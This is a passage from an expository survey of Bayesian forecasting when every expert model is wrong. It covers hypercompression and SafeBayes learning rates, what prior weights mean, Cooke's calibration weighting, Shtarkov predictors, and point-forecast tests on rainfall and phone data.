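The weights moved to models with more and more irrelevant predictors, even though the zero observations lie exactly on the correct line and might be expected to be harmless. Grünwald and van Ommen report in the longer version that the squared error was about three times the optimum until around 100 observations. The forecasts recovered only at much larger samples, and needed even more observations with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. When the noise level was constant, the Bayesian forecasts were excellent with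 either number of predictors.

The mixture's cumulative log loss can exceed the closest expert's by only a small margin. In the run that Grünwald and van Ommen plot, it was lower, by more than 30 nats after about 90 observations. They call this *hypercompression*. If the data came from an expert drawn from the prior, the probability that the mixture would beat that expert by K nats would be at most e^(−K), so a lead of 30 nats is strong evidence that the family or the prior is wrong.

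Each expert must use one noise variance for all observations. The mixture averages many regression functions, which agree when the predictors are zero and disagree elsewhere, so its forecast is correctly narrow at the zero observations and wider at the others. This reduces its log loss on the zero observations, which are half the data, by more than its wrong center increases it on the other half. A forecaster who drew one expert at random according to the weights and used its forecast would lose that benefit, and in the same run this method predicted terribly until about 100 observations.

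The two coin experts are a simple example of this. Their equal average gives the correct probability for a fair coin, while each expert alone loses 0.32 bits more per toss than the average does. So good forecasts from a weighted average are not evidence that the experts with high weights are good.

Low log loss also fails to protect the squared error. For a single regression expert with noise variance σ², expected log loss in nats is

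(expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²),

so for a given σ², a lower log loss means a lower squared error. The formula does not apply to a mixture, which is not a regression of this form. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayes is fine for someone who only cares about log loss. Their result is a problem for anyone who uses the weights to pick a model, or the mixture's average as a point forecast.

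Misspecification is called "bad" if some combination of experts is closer to the source than the best single expert is, and "benign" otherwise. For the coins at 0.2 and 0.8, a source at 0.6 is a bad case, while a source at 0.9 is benign because no combination forecasts above 0.8. If a family already contains all its own averages, as the family of all coins does, any misspecification is benign.

The evidence comes from simulations with data that Grünwald and van Ommen describe as "evilly chosen". The effect is smaller but persists if the easy observations are close to zero rather than exactly zero. Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove that the weights would stay on bad experts forever in an infinite family, but Grünwald and Langford had proved this for a more artificial classification problem.

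### Lowering the learning rate

Their remedy is to weight expert k by w_k exp(−ηL_k), as in online learning, where L_k is the expert's cumulative log loss in nats. They set the learning rate η below the Bayesian value of 1, so each outcome counts as less evidence. With η = 0.1, a surplus of ten heads gives the expert at 0.8 four times the weight of the expert at 0.2, instead of about a million times.

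The right value depends on the source. Let expert θ̃ be the closest to it. Grünwald and van Ommen show that the altered update is equivalent to standard Bayes with a correctly specified family if, for every expert θ, the source's average of

(p_θ(y)/p_θ̃(y))^η

is at most 1. For the two coin experts and a source at 0.6, this holds up to η = 0.29. If the source is at 0.8, so that an expert is true, it holds up to η = 1. For a fair coin no positive η works, because neither expert is closer.

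Analysts do not know the source, so they must estimate η from data. Choosing the η whose mixture has the lowest cumulative log loss fails because it rewards hypercompression and tends to pick values near 1. The *SafeBayes* algorithm instead scores each η by the average loss of a forecaster who draws one expert at random, according to the weights, in every round. This forecaster cannot reduce its loss by combining experts, so the score is low only when the weights favor experts that predict well individually. In the regression experiments, SafeBayes tried 25 values from 1 down to 1/256. Its squared error was far lower than standard Bayes's when the noise assumption was wrong, and only slightly higher when the assumption was right.

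A lower η slows learning. Since x^η is concave, the usual argument for mixtures gives regret of at most (1/η) ln(1/w_k) against expert k, so the bound is ten times larger at η = 0.1 than at η = 1. Grünwald and van Ommen also acknowledge, in the supplementary material to their paper, that lowering η cannot solve every problem caused by misspecification.

Lowering η does not find the best combination either. On the 100 alternating tosses, a mixture with η = 0.1 loses only 103 bits because its weights barely change. But with the 0.6 coin, its weight still concentrates on the expert at 0.8, ten times more slowly. SafeBayes is designed to identify the best single expert, while stacking and Soft-Bayes are designed to find the best combination. When the family is badly misspecified, these goals lead to different weights on the same data.

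## What prior weights mean when no expert is true

Mixtures, fixed share and the Bayes Shtarkov predictor all need weights before any data arrive. In an M-closed problem, an expert's weight can be the probability that it is true. If the forecaster knows that every expert is false, that probability is zero for all of them, so the weights, which are positive and sum to 1, can't be these probabilities.

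### Why the weights cannot be probabilities of truth

Vassend (2019), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, derives the conflict from the axioms of probability. If the forecaster's background knowledge implies that expert k is false, then "k is false" has probability 1 and "k is true" has probability 0. The forecaster cannot use those zeros as weights, because Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by a likelihood, and a weight of zero stays at zero whatever data arrive.

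Scientists routinely face this problem. In one of Vassend's examples, meteorologists model a storm's top wind speed as a constant times a power of the difference between 1010 and its lowest pressure. The formula rests on idealizations that no real storm satisfies, so it is false for every value of its parameters. In another example, linguists put probabilities on family trees in which languages split instantly and then stay separate forever, although they know real languages don't develop that way.

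Some statisticians have proposed using odds instead of probabilities because they regard models as neither true nor false. Vassend replies that if neither of two models can be true, odds of 5 to 1 between them are no easier to interpret than probabilities.

### The probability of being the closest expert

An alternative is to let w_k be the probability that expert k is the closest to the truth. Walker (2013) developed a version of this for independent draws from an unknown source in *Bayesian inference with misspecified models*. De Blasi's *Discussion on article “Bayesian inference with misspecified models” by Stephen G. Walker* explains the argument in two parts. The first part justifies Bayes' rule by the symmetry of the forecasts. If a forecaster's probabilities for sequences of any length never depend on the order of the outcomes, then by de Finetti's theorem the forecasts must have the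 form of a Bayesian mixture. This holds however the data arise, because the condition concerns only the forecaster's probabilities. The second part interprets the weights as information about the parameter with the smallest KL divergence from the source.

Vassend objects that if a prior weight is the probability that expert k is the closest, it doesn't refer to the same hypothesis as the likelihood, as Bayes' rule requires. The likelihood p_k(y) is the probability of the data if expert k is true. To update the weight, the forecaster needs the probability of the data given that k is the closest expert, which the expert doesn't provide.

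An expert's posterior weight can differ greatly from the probability that it is the expert closest to the truth. Suppose the experts are coins with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the forecaster initially considers every value of the real coin's heads probability equally likely. The 0.8 expert is closer if the real value is above 0.5, which has a probability of 0.84 after 55 heads in 100 tosses. Bayes' rule applied to just the two experts, with equal prior weights, gives odds of about a million to one in favor of the 0.8 expert. A learning rate of 0.12 instead of 1 would reproduce the 0.84 in this case, but the forecaster needs the wider family of possible coins to find that rate.

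Vassend's own proposal still assigns the probability to expert k itself but interprets it as the probability that k is closest to the truth. His axioms for these probabilities are the usual ones with "closest to the truth" in place of "true". This removes the contradiction in the prior weights but leaves open how data should change them. Vassend accepts that the new interpretation may sometimes justify an updating rule other than Bayes' rule. He studies such rules in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019), which covers inference when finding the truth is not necessarily the goal.

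The reading also makes the weights depend on the forecaster's purpose. Suppose an engineer uses a straight line to approximate the curve relating pressure to wind speed, and knows that the curve is fairly flat. If the line is for designing a building, the largest error matters most, so steep lines cannot be the closest. If closeness meant the smallest gap between line and curve, any line that crosses the curve would be perfect, and steep lines would deserve more weight because they are more likely to cross it. Vassend concludes that whether a set of weights is rational depends partly on practical goals. This objection is much weaker for a forecaster who has already chosen log loss, because KL divergence is then the natural measure of closeness.

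On another reading, which Vassend credits to the philosopher Jan Sprenger, w_k is the probability that expert k would be true if one of the experts were. Vassend takes the "if" to refer to the possible world most similar to ours in which some expert is true. Ranking worlds by similarity then gives the same order as ranking experts by closeness, so the two readings agree. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, considers this basically right but finds that the technical details need correction.

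More simply, a forecaster can also suppose that one of the experts generated the data. Bayes' rule is then correct, and so are the million-to-one odds in the example, because if the coin were one of the two, it would almost certainly be the one at 0.8. But the forecaster has to predict the real coin. If that coin is close to fair, 0.8 is a poor forecast for the next toss, even though it follows from the false supposition.

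The closest expert is not always worth finding, either. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, point out that when a model is misspecified, estimates approach a parameter value that often differs from the quantity economists care about. They study Bayesian decision-makers in a linear estimation problem and identify sequences of priors under which the updated weights concentrate on the value that estimates approach, but the result fails if the priors change slightly.

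In a strict M-open problem, there is no source for an expert to be close to. The forecaster can still ask which expert will have the lowest loss on the data that arrive.

### The chance of turning out best

Clarke and Yao treat a predictor in an M-open problem as an action, and its weight as an indication of "how likely it is to be optimal". *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) similarly interprets a model's updated weight as the probability that it is the most useful in its family. Its example of a false but useful theory is Newtonian mechanics. Clarke and Yao's interpretation conflicts with their own definition of M-open problems, in which the idea of a best predictor makes no sense. The conflict disappears if "optimal" means having the lowest cumulative loss over a stated horizon, because at least one expert always does.

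Even so, an expert's prior weight is not generally the probability that it will turn out best. For example, the coin experts at 0.5 and 0.75 might have equal weights. Over one toss, the second expert does better exactly when the toss is heads, which has probability 0.625 under the mixture. Over four tosses, it does better when there are at least three heads, which has probability 0.525 under the mixture. As the horizon grows, this probability approaches the expert's weight of 0.5. A forecaster who trusted the mixture completely would therefore give the second expert a different chance of being best at each horizon, even though its weight stayed the same.

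A forecaster who trusts some distribution over sequences also doesn't need weights. Forecasting with that distribution minimizes the forecaster's expected log loss. The distribution determines each expert's chance of turning out best, but the forecaster doesn't need those chances to make the forecast.

The reading is more useful for a forecaster who has opinions about the contest between the experts but none about the data in detail. Let π_k be the forecaster's probability that expert k will turn out best. The mixture's regret is at most ln(1/w_k) if k is best, so the average of this bound is

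Σ π_k ln(1/w_k).

The average bound is smallest when w_k = π_k, because any other weights raise it by the KL divergence of w from π. With opinions of 0.9 and 0.1 about two experts, matching weights give an average bound of 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for equal weights. This is a good reason to set the weights equal to those opinions, even if no expert is true. However, matching weights do not necessarily minimize the average regret, which is often much smaller than the bound. The argument also applies only to the starting weights. Bayes' rule does not turn them into the updated probability that each expert is best, for the same reason that it does not track the probability of being closest.

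### An allowance of regret

The same bound gives the weights a meaning that doesn't involve probability. The forecaster's choice of w_k limits how far the mixture can fall behind expert k, and the limit is ln(1/w_k). Because the weights add up to 1, lowering the limit for one expert raises it for others.

Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 correspond to allowances of 1, 2 and 2 bits. These are also the lengths of the code words 0, 10 and 11, which could name the three experts in a computer file without ambiguity. Grünwald and Roos explain the general connection with the Kraft inequality, which guarantees that any probabilities on a countable list have a code whose word lengths are minus their logarithms, up to rounding. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* therefore accepts a prior on distributions that are all wrong, since the prior is a tool for getting short codes.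 A Bayesian who treats the prior as a degree of belief is in a more awkward position, because the prior gives probability 1 to the claim that one of the distributions is true, and the Bayesian knows this claim is false.

The budget is slightly more generous than the sum suggests. A predictor q keeps its regret against every expert within the allowances a_k if q(yⁿ) is at least exp(−a_k) p_k(yⁿ) for every expert and sequence. Some predictor can do this exactly when

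Σ over yⁿ of max over k of exp(−a_k) p_k(yⁿ) ≤ 1.

Weights that add up to 1 always satisfy this condition, but if the experts' forecasts overlap, the weights can add up to more than 1 and still satisfy it. For the coins at 0.5 and 0.75 over four tosses, the Shtarkov predictor achieves an allowance of 0.35 nats for both experts, although exp(−0.35) + exp(−0.35) is about 1.4. By 100 tosses, the two experts' forecasts for the whole sequence barely overlap, and the smallest equal allowances are close to ln 2 again.

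Allowances can reflect needs as well as beliefs. Suppose a water agency must be able to show that its flood forecasts never do much worse than the official model's. It can give that model a weight of 0.5, which limits its total regret against the model to 0.69 nats, even if its staff think another model will probably predict best. This choice is a sensible use of the budget if weights are allowances, though it would be a mistake if they were chances of being best.

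This reading still applies under the strictest definition of M-open, because the guarantee holds on every sequence. Its main weakness is that it doesn't determine how to divide the budget. A forecaster with no special obligations will usually want small allowances for the experts that seem likely to do well, so the weights again depend on opinions about the experts' performance. With a continuous family, the allowance for any single expert is infinite, so the forecaster must divide the budget among ranges of similar experts.

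### Reliability

Clarke and Chanda write that in M-open problems the status of w as a prior is unclear. They suggest treating it as a preference for some experts over others before the data arrive, "perhaps in the sense of reliability". As in Clarke and Yao's reading, the experts are actions the forecaster may take rather than descriptions of the world.

People often use starting weights to express how much they trust each expert. Clarke and Yao discuss a contest that Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which about 800 men guessed the dressed weight of an ox. They give each of the 787 valid guesses a weight of 1/787, because nothing favors one man over another. These weights express equal trust in the men, not a 1 in 787 chance that each was exactly right. The average guess was closer to the ox's weight than the median.

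The reading becomes doubtful once data arrive. Suppose one expert always gives an event probability 0.8 and another always gives it 0.6. The forecaster trusts the second more and starts with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Each occurrence of the event multiplies the first expert's weight, relative to the second's, by 0.8/0.6 = 4/3. After seven occurrences in a row the first expert's weight is 0.45, and after eight it is 0.53, which is more than the second's.

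Bayes' rule can rank the experts, but a high weight is no evidence that an expert is any good, because the rule updates the weights using only differences in cumulative log loss. If the experts had given the event probabilities of 0.08 and 0.06, the ratio would also be 4/3, and the weights would be identical after every outcome. Yet both experts would be terrible, since they would keep giving a low probability to an event that always happens.

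*Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* also points out that, as the record grows, methods that would find the true model in an M-closed problem eventually give all the weight to the closest model in an M-open one, and that this model can still be arbitrarily far from the truth.

Prior weights also differ from measures of reliability because they must sum to one. If a forecaster weights two experts equally and then finds a third who is just as good, the equal weights fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although no expert has become less reliable.

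Prior weights can be read more narrowly, as describing the experts' relative performance, real or imagined. Bayes' rule measures that performance in cumulative log loss, where prior odds of 9 to 1 are equivalent to a lead of ln 9 = 2.20 nats. In the example, the first expert gains 0.288 nats with each occurrence, so it needs eight occurrences to overcome that lead. A forecaster who has seen one expert beat another by 2.20 nats on an earlier, comparable record can therefore start at 9 to 1, exactly as if the mixture had been running all along. Someone without such a record can ask how large a lead the trusted expert deserves.

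### Measured reliability in Cooke's method

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way of weighting human experts that measures reliability more directly. The analyst first asks the experts "seed" questions, whose answers they don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers to many such questions should fall into the four resulting intervals about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

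The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from these percentages by at least as much as this expert did. With s_i as the observed fraction in interval i, p_i as the expected one and N as the number of questions, the analyst computes

2N Σ s_i ln(s_i/p_i)

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The sum is the KL divergence of the observed fractions from the expected ones. A second score measures how narrow the expert's intervals are, since very wide intervals could be well calibrated and useless. The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The combined forecast is a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

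Suppose there are 20 seed questions. If the correct answers fall into an expert's four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, the expert's calibration score is 1. If five fall into each interval, half of the answers lie outside a range that should contain 90% of them, and the score is about 0.00014. An expert with that score will normally get no weight, however narrow the intervals are.

An expert's calibration score does not depend on the other experts, so all of them can fail a calibration check. Bayesian weights cannot show that every expert has failed. In the earlier example, the expert at 0.8 has a weight of 0.998 after the event occurs 30 times in a row. But a run of 30 would happen only about once in 800 attempts if the probability of 0.8 were correct, and about once in 4.5 million if 0.6 were correct, so a calibration check would reject both experts.

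Cooke's score also reflects more than reliability. It measures the evidence against perfect calibration, so it falls as questions accumulate even if an expert's habits stay the same. With 40 questions and ten answers in each interval, the overconfident expert's score would drop from 0.00014 to about 7 in a billion. The method also depends on the seed questions resembling the ones that matter, much as a lead in log loss does. It gives a forecaster a sound way to choose experts or starting weights, but the weights will not preserve what the scores measured, because Bayes' rule updates them using only log loss from the first outcome onwards.

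### Listing an expert twice

Suppose a forecaster with equal weights on the coins at 0.5 and 0.75 accidentally lists the second one twice. If all three entries get equal weights, the coin at 0.75 has two-thirds of the total, and the mixture's first forecast for heads rises from 0.625 to 0.667, even though the world and the available forecasts are the same. The limit on regret against the coin at 0.75 falls from 0.69 to 0.41 nats, while the limit for the fair coin rises from 0.69 to 1.10 nats.

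The unweighted Shtarkov predictor is unaffected, because a duplicate cannot change which expert gives a sequence the highest probability. Stacking is unaffected too.

The forecaster can keep the mixture's forecasts unchanged by dividing the original weight between the copies. This doesn't work for the Bayes Shtarkov predictor, because it takes the maximum of the weighted likelihoods instead of their sum. Two copies, each with a weight of 1/4, therefore count as one expert with a weight of 1/4. The table gives each predictor's probability of heads on the first toss, with a horizon of one toss for the Bayes Shtarkov predictor.

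| List of experts | Mixture | Bayes Shtarkov |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.75, equal weights | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 0.75 listed twice, three equal weights | 0.667 | 0.600 |
| 0.75 listed twice, its weight divided | 0.625 | 0.500 |

Duplicates also cause trouble for several readings of the weights. If the coin at 0.75 is the closest expert, so is its copy, and the probabilities of being closest then add up to more than 1. Vassend's axioms handle this by adding probabilities only when at most one of the experts can be closest. If the weights measure reliability, each copy deserves as much trust as the expert would alone, so the weights again don't add up to 1. Cooke's method gives both copies the same score but then averages over the list, so an expert who appears twice has twice the influence. The allowance reading has the clearest answer, which is that a second allowance for staying close to the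 same forecasts wastes part of the budget.

Exact copies of a model are easy to remove, but a list is more likely to contain near copies, such as a dozen river models that differ only in one minor setting. Equal weights then favor whichever approach has the most variants, so a forecaster who wants to avoid this has to group the models before weighting them.

### Weights that only equalize regret

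Some prior weights don't reflect anyone's opinion of the experts. The Jeffreys prior, for example, depends only on the family of experts, and it makes regret nearly the same whichever expert turns out best. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that Bayesian statistics has no principle comparable to this worst-case approach for choosing priors, and so allows more freedom in the choice.

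The exact weights that reproduce the Shtarkov predictor are even harder to interpret as beliefs. They change with the horizon, although a forecaster's view of a coin should not depend on how many times someone plans to toss it. They can also be negative, and they are not unique, since Barron and colleagues prove that any n + 1 distinct coins can be weighted to reproduce the predictor for n tosses. For example, each of the following three sets of weights gives the Shtarkov predictor for two tosses.

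| Heads probabilities of the coins | Weights |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 1.2, −1.4, 1.2 |
| 0.113, 0.887 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The fair coin has a weight of 0.4 in the first set, −1.4 in the second and none in the third, but all three sets give the same forecasts. Barron and colleagues remark that about half as many coins should be enough if the forecaster can also choose the coins' biases, and the third set illustrates this. They stress that a negative weight is not a negative probability of anything observable.

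These weights avoid every objection to interpreting weights as beliefs because they make no claim about which expert will do well. They also do not incorporate a forecaster's knowledge, such as confidence that 100 tosses will not be nearly all heads or all tails. Vassend suspects that default priors have become popular partly because statisticians do not know how to express background information about models they know are false.

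### Handicaps inside a maximum

The Bayes Shtarkov predictor adds a penalty of ln(1/w(θ)) to each expert's cumulative loss, so experts with lower weights get larger penalties. It then minimizes the largest possible excess of its own loss over the lowest penalized loss. Before normalization, the probability it assigns to a sequence depends only on the expert with the lowest penalized loss on that sequence, whereas every expert contributes to the probability a mixture assigns.

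These weights can be read as handicaps even if the forecaster assumes no true distribution. An expert with a handicap of one nat must beat an unhandicapped rival by more than one nat to become the benchmark. Miyaguchi describes the weights as embodying a subjective view of the true distribution, but that reading requires the forecaster to assume that one exists.

With a continuous family, this makes it risky to use an ordinary prior density as a set of weights. Relabeling evenly weighted coins by their log odds, for example, lowers the Bayes Shtarkov predictor's probability of two heads in two tosses from 0.40 to 0.31. In log odds, the even density becomes θ(1 − θ), where θ is the probability of heads. With this density inside the maximum, the weighted likelihood of two heads is θ³(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 3/4 with a value of 27/256. For a mixed pair it is θ²(1 − θ)², which peaks at θ =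 1/2 with a value of 16/256. The probability of two heads is then

27 / (27 + 27 + 16 + 16) = 27/86 = 0.314.

The mixture's probability stays at 1/3 because relabeling doesn't change the weight of each range of coins. For example, coins between 0.4 and 0.6 have 20% of the weight before and after relabeling.

The heights of a density do not express preferences between individual experts, because they depend on the scale used for the parameter. If the fair coin and the coin at 0.9 have equal density on the scale of θ, the fair coin has 0.25/0.09 ≈ 2.8 times the density of the other on the scale of log odds. A forecaster who wants to express how strongly they prefer one coin to another must choose that ratio directly. Miyaguchi's definition assigns each weight to a distribution rather than a parameter value, so changing the labels has no effect.

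A forecaster who already has a prior density w(θ) for a mixture can convert it into a handicap weight v(θ) for the minimax regret predictor. The two predictors agree asymptotically if w(θ) is proportional to v(θ)√|I(θ)|, where I is the Fisher information, a result that *Testing Order Constraints* (2014) takes from a book by Grünwald. For a uniform density over a coin's bias θ, v(θ) is √(θ(1 − θ)). The conversion is accurate even for two tosses.

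| Predictor | Two heads | Each mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixture | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Bayes Shtarkov, v = √(θ(1 − θ)) | 0.337 | 0.163 |
| Bayes Shtarkov, v = 1 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Bayes Shtarkov, v = θ(1 − θ) | 0.314 | 0.186 |

Without the conversion, a density that works well in a mixture can leave the Bayes Shtarkov predictor undefined. Clarke and Chanda use weights proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1) for coins and allow α and β to be any positive numbers. Setting both to ½ gives the Jeffreys prior, whose density rises without limit near 0 and 1. If every toss is heads, the weighted likelihood θⁿ/√(θ(1 − θ)) is unbounded, so the normalizer is infinite. The predictor exists only if α and β are both at least 1. Under the conversion rule, the handicap weights that match the Jeffreys prior are equal for all coins and give the ordinary Shtarkov predictor.

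## How the predictors have performed on data

Few researchers have tried Shtarkov predictors on data that they regard as M-open. Bertrand Clarke co-wrote all three studies described here. The two recent ones score each predictor by how far its single-number predictions fall from the outcomes, although Shtarkov's theory concerns whole densities.

### From a density to a single number

Clarke and Chanda turn a Shtarkov density into a point forecast by taking its mode, the value where the density is highest. They ignore the density's spread because they do not assume the data follow any distribution. To find the mode, they hold the past outcomes fixed, add a candidate y for the next one, and calculate the maximized likelihood of the longer record. The forecast is the y that makes this likelihood largest. The normalizer does not depend on y, so the calculation works even if the normalizer is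 infinite.

For normal experts with a known variance, the forecast is the running mean. After n outcomes with average ȳ, the best expert is the one centered on ȳ. If the next outcome is also ȳ, that expert remains the best and gives it the highest density any expert gives to any value. After any other outcome, the best expert would give that outcome a lower density. Clarke and Chanda derive the same forecast by calculus and show that it is the same when the variance is also unknown.

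A normal prior density for the mean pulls the forecast towards the prior's center. If that center is 0 and the prior and the experts all have variance 1, nine outcomes averaging 5 give a forecast of 4.5, and 99 outcomes with the same average give 4.95. The Bayesian mixture with the same weights has the same mode, so a test that scores only point forecasts cannot distinguish the two methods for these experts.

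The mode can be a poor forecast when the density is skewed. With exponential experts, it is always zero. With gamma experts of fixed shape α above 1, Clarke and Chanda's forecast is

n(α − 1)ȳ / (nα + 1),

which is about half the running mean if α = 2. Suppose the next outcome really has a gamma density with shape 2 and mean 5. The expected absolute error is 3.02 for a forecast at the mode of 2.5, 2.71 at the mean, and 2.63 at the median of 4.2. The median always minimizes expected absolute error, and the mean minimizes expected squared error. The mode suits a forecaster who gains only from hitting the outcome almost exactly.

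### A favorable result for the weighted version

Le and Clarke (2016), in *Using the Bayesian Shtarkov solution for predictions*, tested the Bayes Shtarkov predictor, which weights each expert's likelihood before maximizing. They report that it had lower predictive error than several general methods whenever the numerical approximation to the Shtarkov solution was "reasonable". Two of these methods were additive models, which sum the separate effects of the input variables. The others used stacking or bagging, which averages predictors fitted to random resamples of the data. They combined support vector machines, Nadaraya–Watson estimators (which average the outcomes of similar past cases) and draws from a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions.

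The condition about the approximation matters because few Shtarkov predictors have a closed form outside well-behaved families, as Clarke and Chanda note. A forecaster has to judge the approximation before the outcomes arrive, so if researchers exclude poor approximations after seeing their errors, the remaining results will look better than a forecaster could have achieved. None of the competitors that Le and Clarke name is a Bayesian mixture of the same experts, so the advantage may have come from the choice of experts rather than from Shtarkov's method of combining them.

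### Rainfall and phone movements

In *Point Prediction for Streaming Data*, Chanda, Vinodchandran and Clarke (2024) tested the simplest Shtarkov forecast, the running mean, and it usually lost. They used 5,000 rainfall values from Colombia, 5,000 from India, 6,838 from the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, and 10,000 movement readings from phone accelerometers, which they split into quarters. They used the first 10% of each record to start the predictors and scored them by average absolute error.

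One competitor forecasts the median of a histogram of past outcomes, and another forecasts its mean. Both estimate the histogram with a Count-Min sketch, which uses random hash functions to assign many intervals to fewer counters. A Dirichlet process predictor averages the past outcomes with a prior guess. Two Gaussian process predictors treat the outcomes as noisy values of a random function. One adds a random bias intended to stop the predictor from converging as if the data had a true distribution.

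The table gives errors from a later revision of *Point Prediction for Streaming Data*. The Gaussian process (GP) methods use 200 cluster centers that summarize the past data, and the other methods use every outcome.

| Data | Shtarkov (running mean) | Histogram median | Histogram mean | Dirichlet | GP, random bias | GP, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 986.8 | 944.8 | 1,006.8 | 989.1 | 946.9 | 1,000.5 |
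| India | 1,227 | 1,054 | 1,231 | 1,237 | 1,050 | 1,065 |
| Bhubaneswar | 9.633 | 7.102 | 9.619 | 9.934 | 8.613 | 7.460 |
| Phone, 1st quarter | 0.336 | 0.340 | 0.326 | 0.336 | 0.305 | 0.346 |
| Phone, 2nd quarter | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.353 |
| Phone, 3rd quarter | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.069 | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.395 |
| Phone, 4th quarter | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.383 |

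The running mean's error is 4% higher than the histogram median's in Colombia, 16% higher in India and 36% higher in Bhubaneswar. On the phone data, the two errors are almost equal.

The study describes the Colombian and Indian values as daily rainfall in millimeters, but average errors near 1,000 mm a day are implausible, so the units or the time period are probably wrong. The 2024 version listed the running mean's error as 1,049 in India and 0.770 in the first phone quarter. The revised figures of 1,227 and 0.336 are easier to believe because they are close to the histogram mean's errors, and the two predictors should make similar forecasts.

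Chanda and colleagues also applied the Shtarkov formula to the 200 cluster centers. Its error fell to 1,050 in India, tying for the best result, but rose to 10.476 in Bhubaneswar, the worst of the ten methods there. When applied to the centers, the formula counts each one once, however many outcomes it represents, so the forecast is no longer the running mean. These changes come more from how the researchers summarized the data than from any property of Shtarkov's solution.

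### Why the median did better

Rainfall is usually skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones, and on such data forecasting the median gives a lower average absolute error than forecasting the mean. Suppose six days out of ten are dry and the other four each have 10 mm of rain. Forecasting the mean, 4 mm, gives an average absolute error of 4.8 mm, while forecasting the median, zero, gives 4.0 mm. The mean has the lower average squared error, 24 against 40.

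Several of the competing methods also make nearly the same forecast. After 1,000 outcomes, the Dirichlet predictor gives 1,000/1,001 of its weight to the running mean, and the histogram mean is also close to the running mean. On each rainfall record, the errors of these two methods and the Shtarkov forecast are within about 3% of one another, so the results are better evidence about means and medians than about theories of prediction.

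Hashing did not save memory in these tests either. For Colombia and India, the sketch used 500 counters, 50 for each of ten hash functions, to track 100 intervals. An ordinary histogram would have needed only 100 counters.

If each expert had a Laplace density instead of a normal one, the Shtarkov point forecast would be the running median. A Laplace density falls exponentially on both sides of its center μ, so its log loss is |y − μ|/b plus a constant, where b sets the width. The best expert in hindsight is therefore centered on the median of the data, and the rest of the argument is the same as for normal experts. Chanda and colleagues conjecture that other parametric families would perform much like the normal one, but the Laplace family would come close to matching their most successful method.

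The Gaussian process results may also have a simple explanation. Without the random bias, the method assumes that the data average zero. With the study's settings, it would forecast only about 6 after a long run of outcomes equal to 10. This may be why its error on the last three phone quarters is 0.35 to 0.40, compared with about 0.03 for the running mean. In Bhubaneswar, the same pull towards zero may have helped by lowering the forecasts. Chanda and colleagues suggest instead that the random bias was unnecessary there because the Bhubaneswar record is more regular than the Colombian one.

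### Twelve predictors on six data sets

Clarke and Chanda extended the comparison to 12 predictors. They added a conformal predictor, which builds an interval of values that resemble the past data and forecasts its midpoint, and a Gaussian process with a different bias for each outcome. Their data were the Colombian rainfall record, the phone readings, Walmart sales, prices paid by shoppers in Istanbul, the ratio of assessed value to sale price for real estate, and the occupancy of car parks in Birmingham. They used the first 5,000 rows of the rainfall record and the first 10,000 rows of each other data set. The Shtarkov forecast was again the running mean, computed in one version from all the outcomes and in another from cluster centers.

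They also measured how each predictor's error changed as they added random noise to the data, and wanted the error to start low and rise slowly. For each data set, they gave a point to every method they judged a top performer, a procedure they call "purely heuristic and subjective". The histogram median computed from all the outcomes got five points. Its cluster-center version and the three Gaussian process methods got two each, and the other methods got none. However, their descriptions of the individual graphs name the histogram median among the best on only four data sets.

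Clarke and Chanda excluded any method whose error stayed flat as the noise increased, because they considered such methods insensitive to the data. On both the Walmart and the Istanbul data, this rule excluded the two Shtarkov versions, the two Dirichlet versions and the conformal predictor, so the Shtarkov predictor's score of zero doesn't mean that it had a high error on every data set.

A flat curve is not necessarily a fault. If an outcome is 500 above the forecast, noise that adds or subtracts 100 with equal probability leaves the average absolute error at 500. The noise also largely cancels out in the running mean. The error may therefore barely change in skewed data with few outcomes near the mean. This may not fully explain the flat curve, since the error of the histogram mean rose on the Walmart data.

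Clarke and Chanda conclude that Gaussian process and hash-based methods are likely to do best overall on M-open data. They do not recommend discarding the others, because they tested only the simplest Shtarkov and conformal methods. Chanda and colleagues tentatively conclude that forecasters can omit Shtarkov and Dirichlet predictors. A few tests of the running mean cannot support that advice for Shtarkov predictors in general.

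The choice of data weakens the conclusions further. In the 2024 version, Chanda and colleagues say they chose data sets that "illustrate our general points". They also say they left out results on simulated data with a known model, where their new methods did relatively poorly, because such data are not M-open. When several simple methods did unexpectedly well on the phone data, they suggested in the revised version that these data might be among the less complex M-open cases. If researchers judge complexity partly by which methods succeed, the results cannot show whether their methods suit complex data.

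### What a test under log loss would add

Absolute error depends only on the point forecast taken from a forecast density. If two forecasters issue normal densities with the same center, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with 10, and the outcome is 5 away from the center, both have an absolute error of 5. But the first has a log loss of 13.4 nats and the second has a log loss of 3.3 nats. Low regret under log loss therefore guarantees little about absolute error, and a predictor can have a high absolute error while still meeting its regret guarantee.

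Chanda and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call it desirable in a prequential setting. But cumulative log loss also satisfies the prequential principle, so the principle is no reason to avoid log loss.

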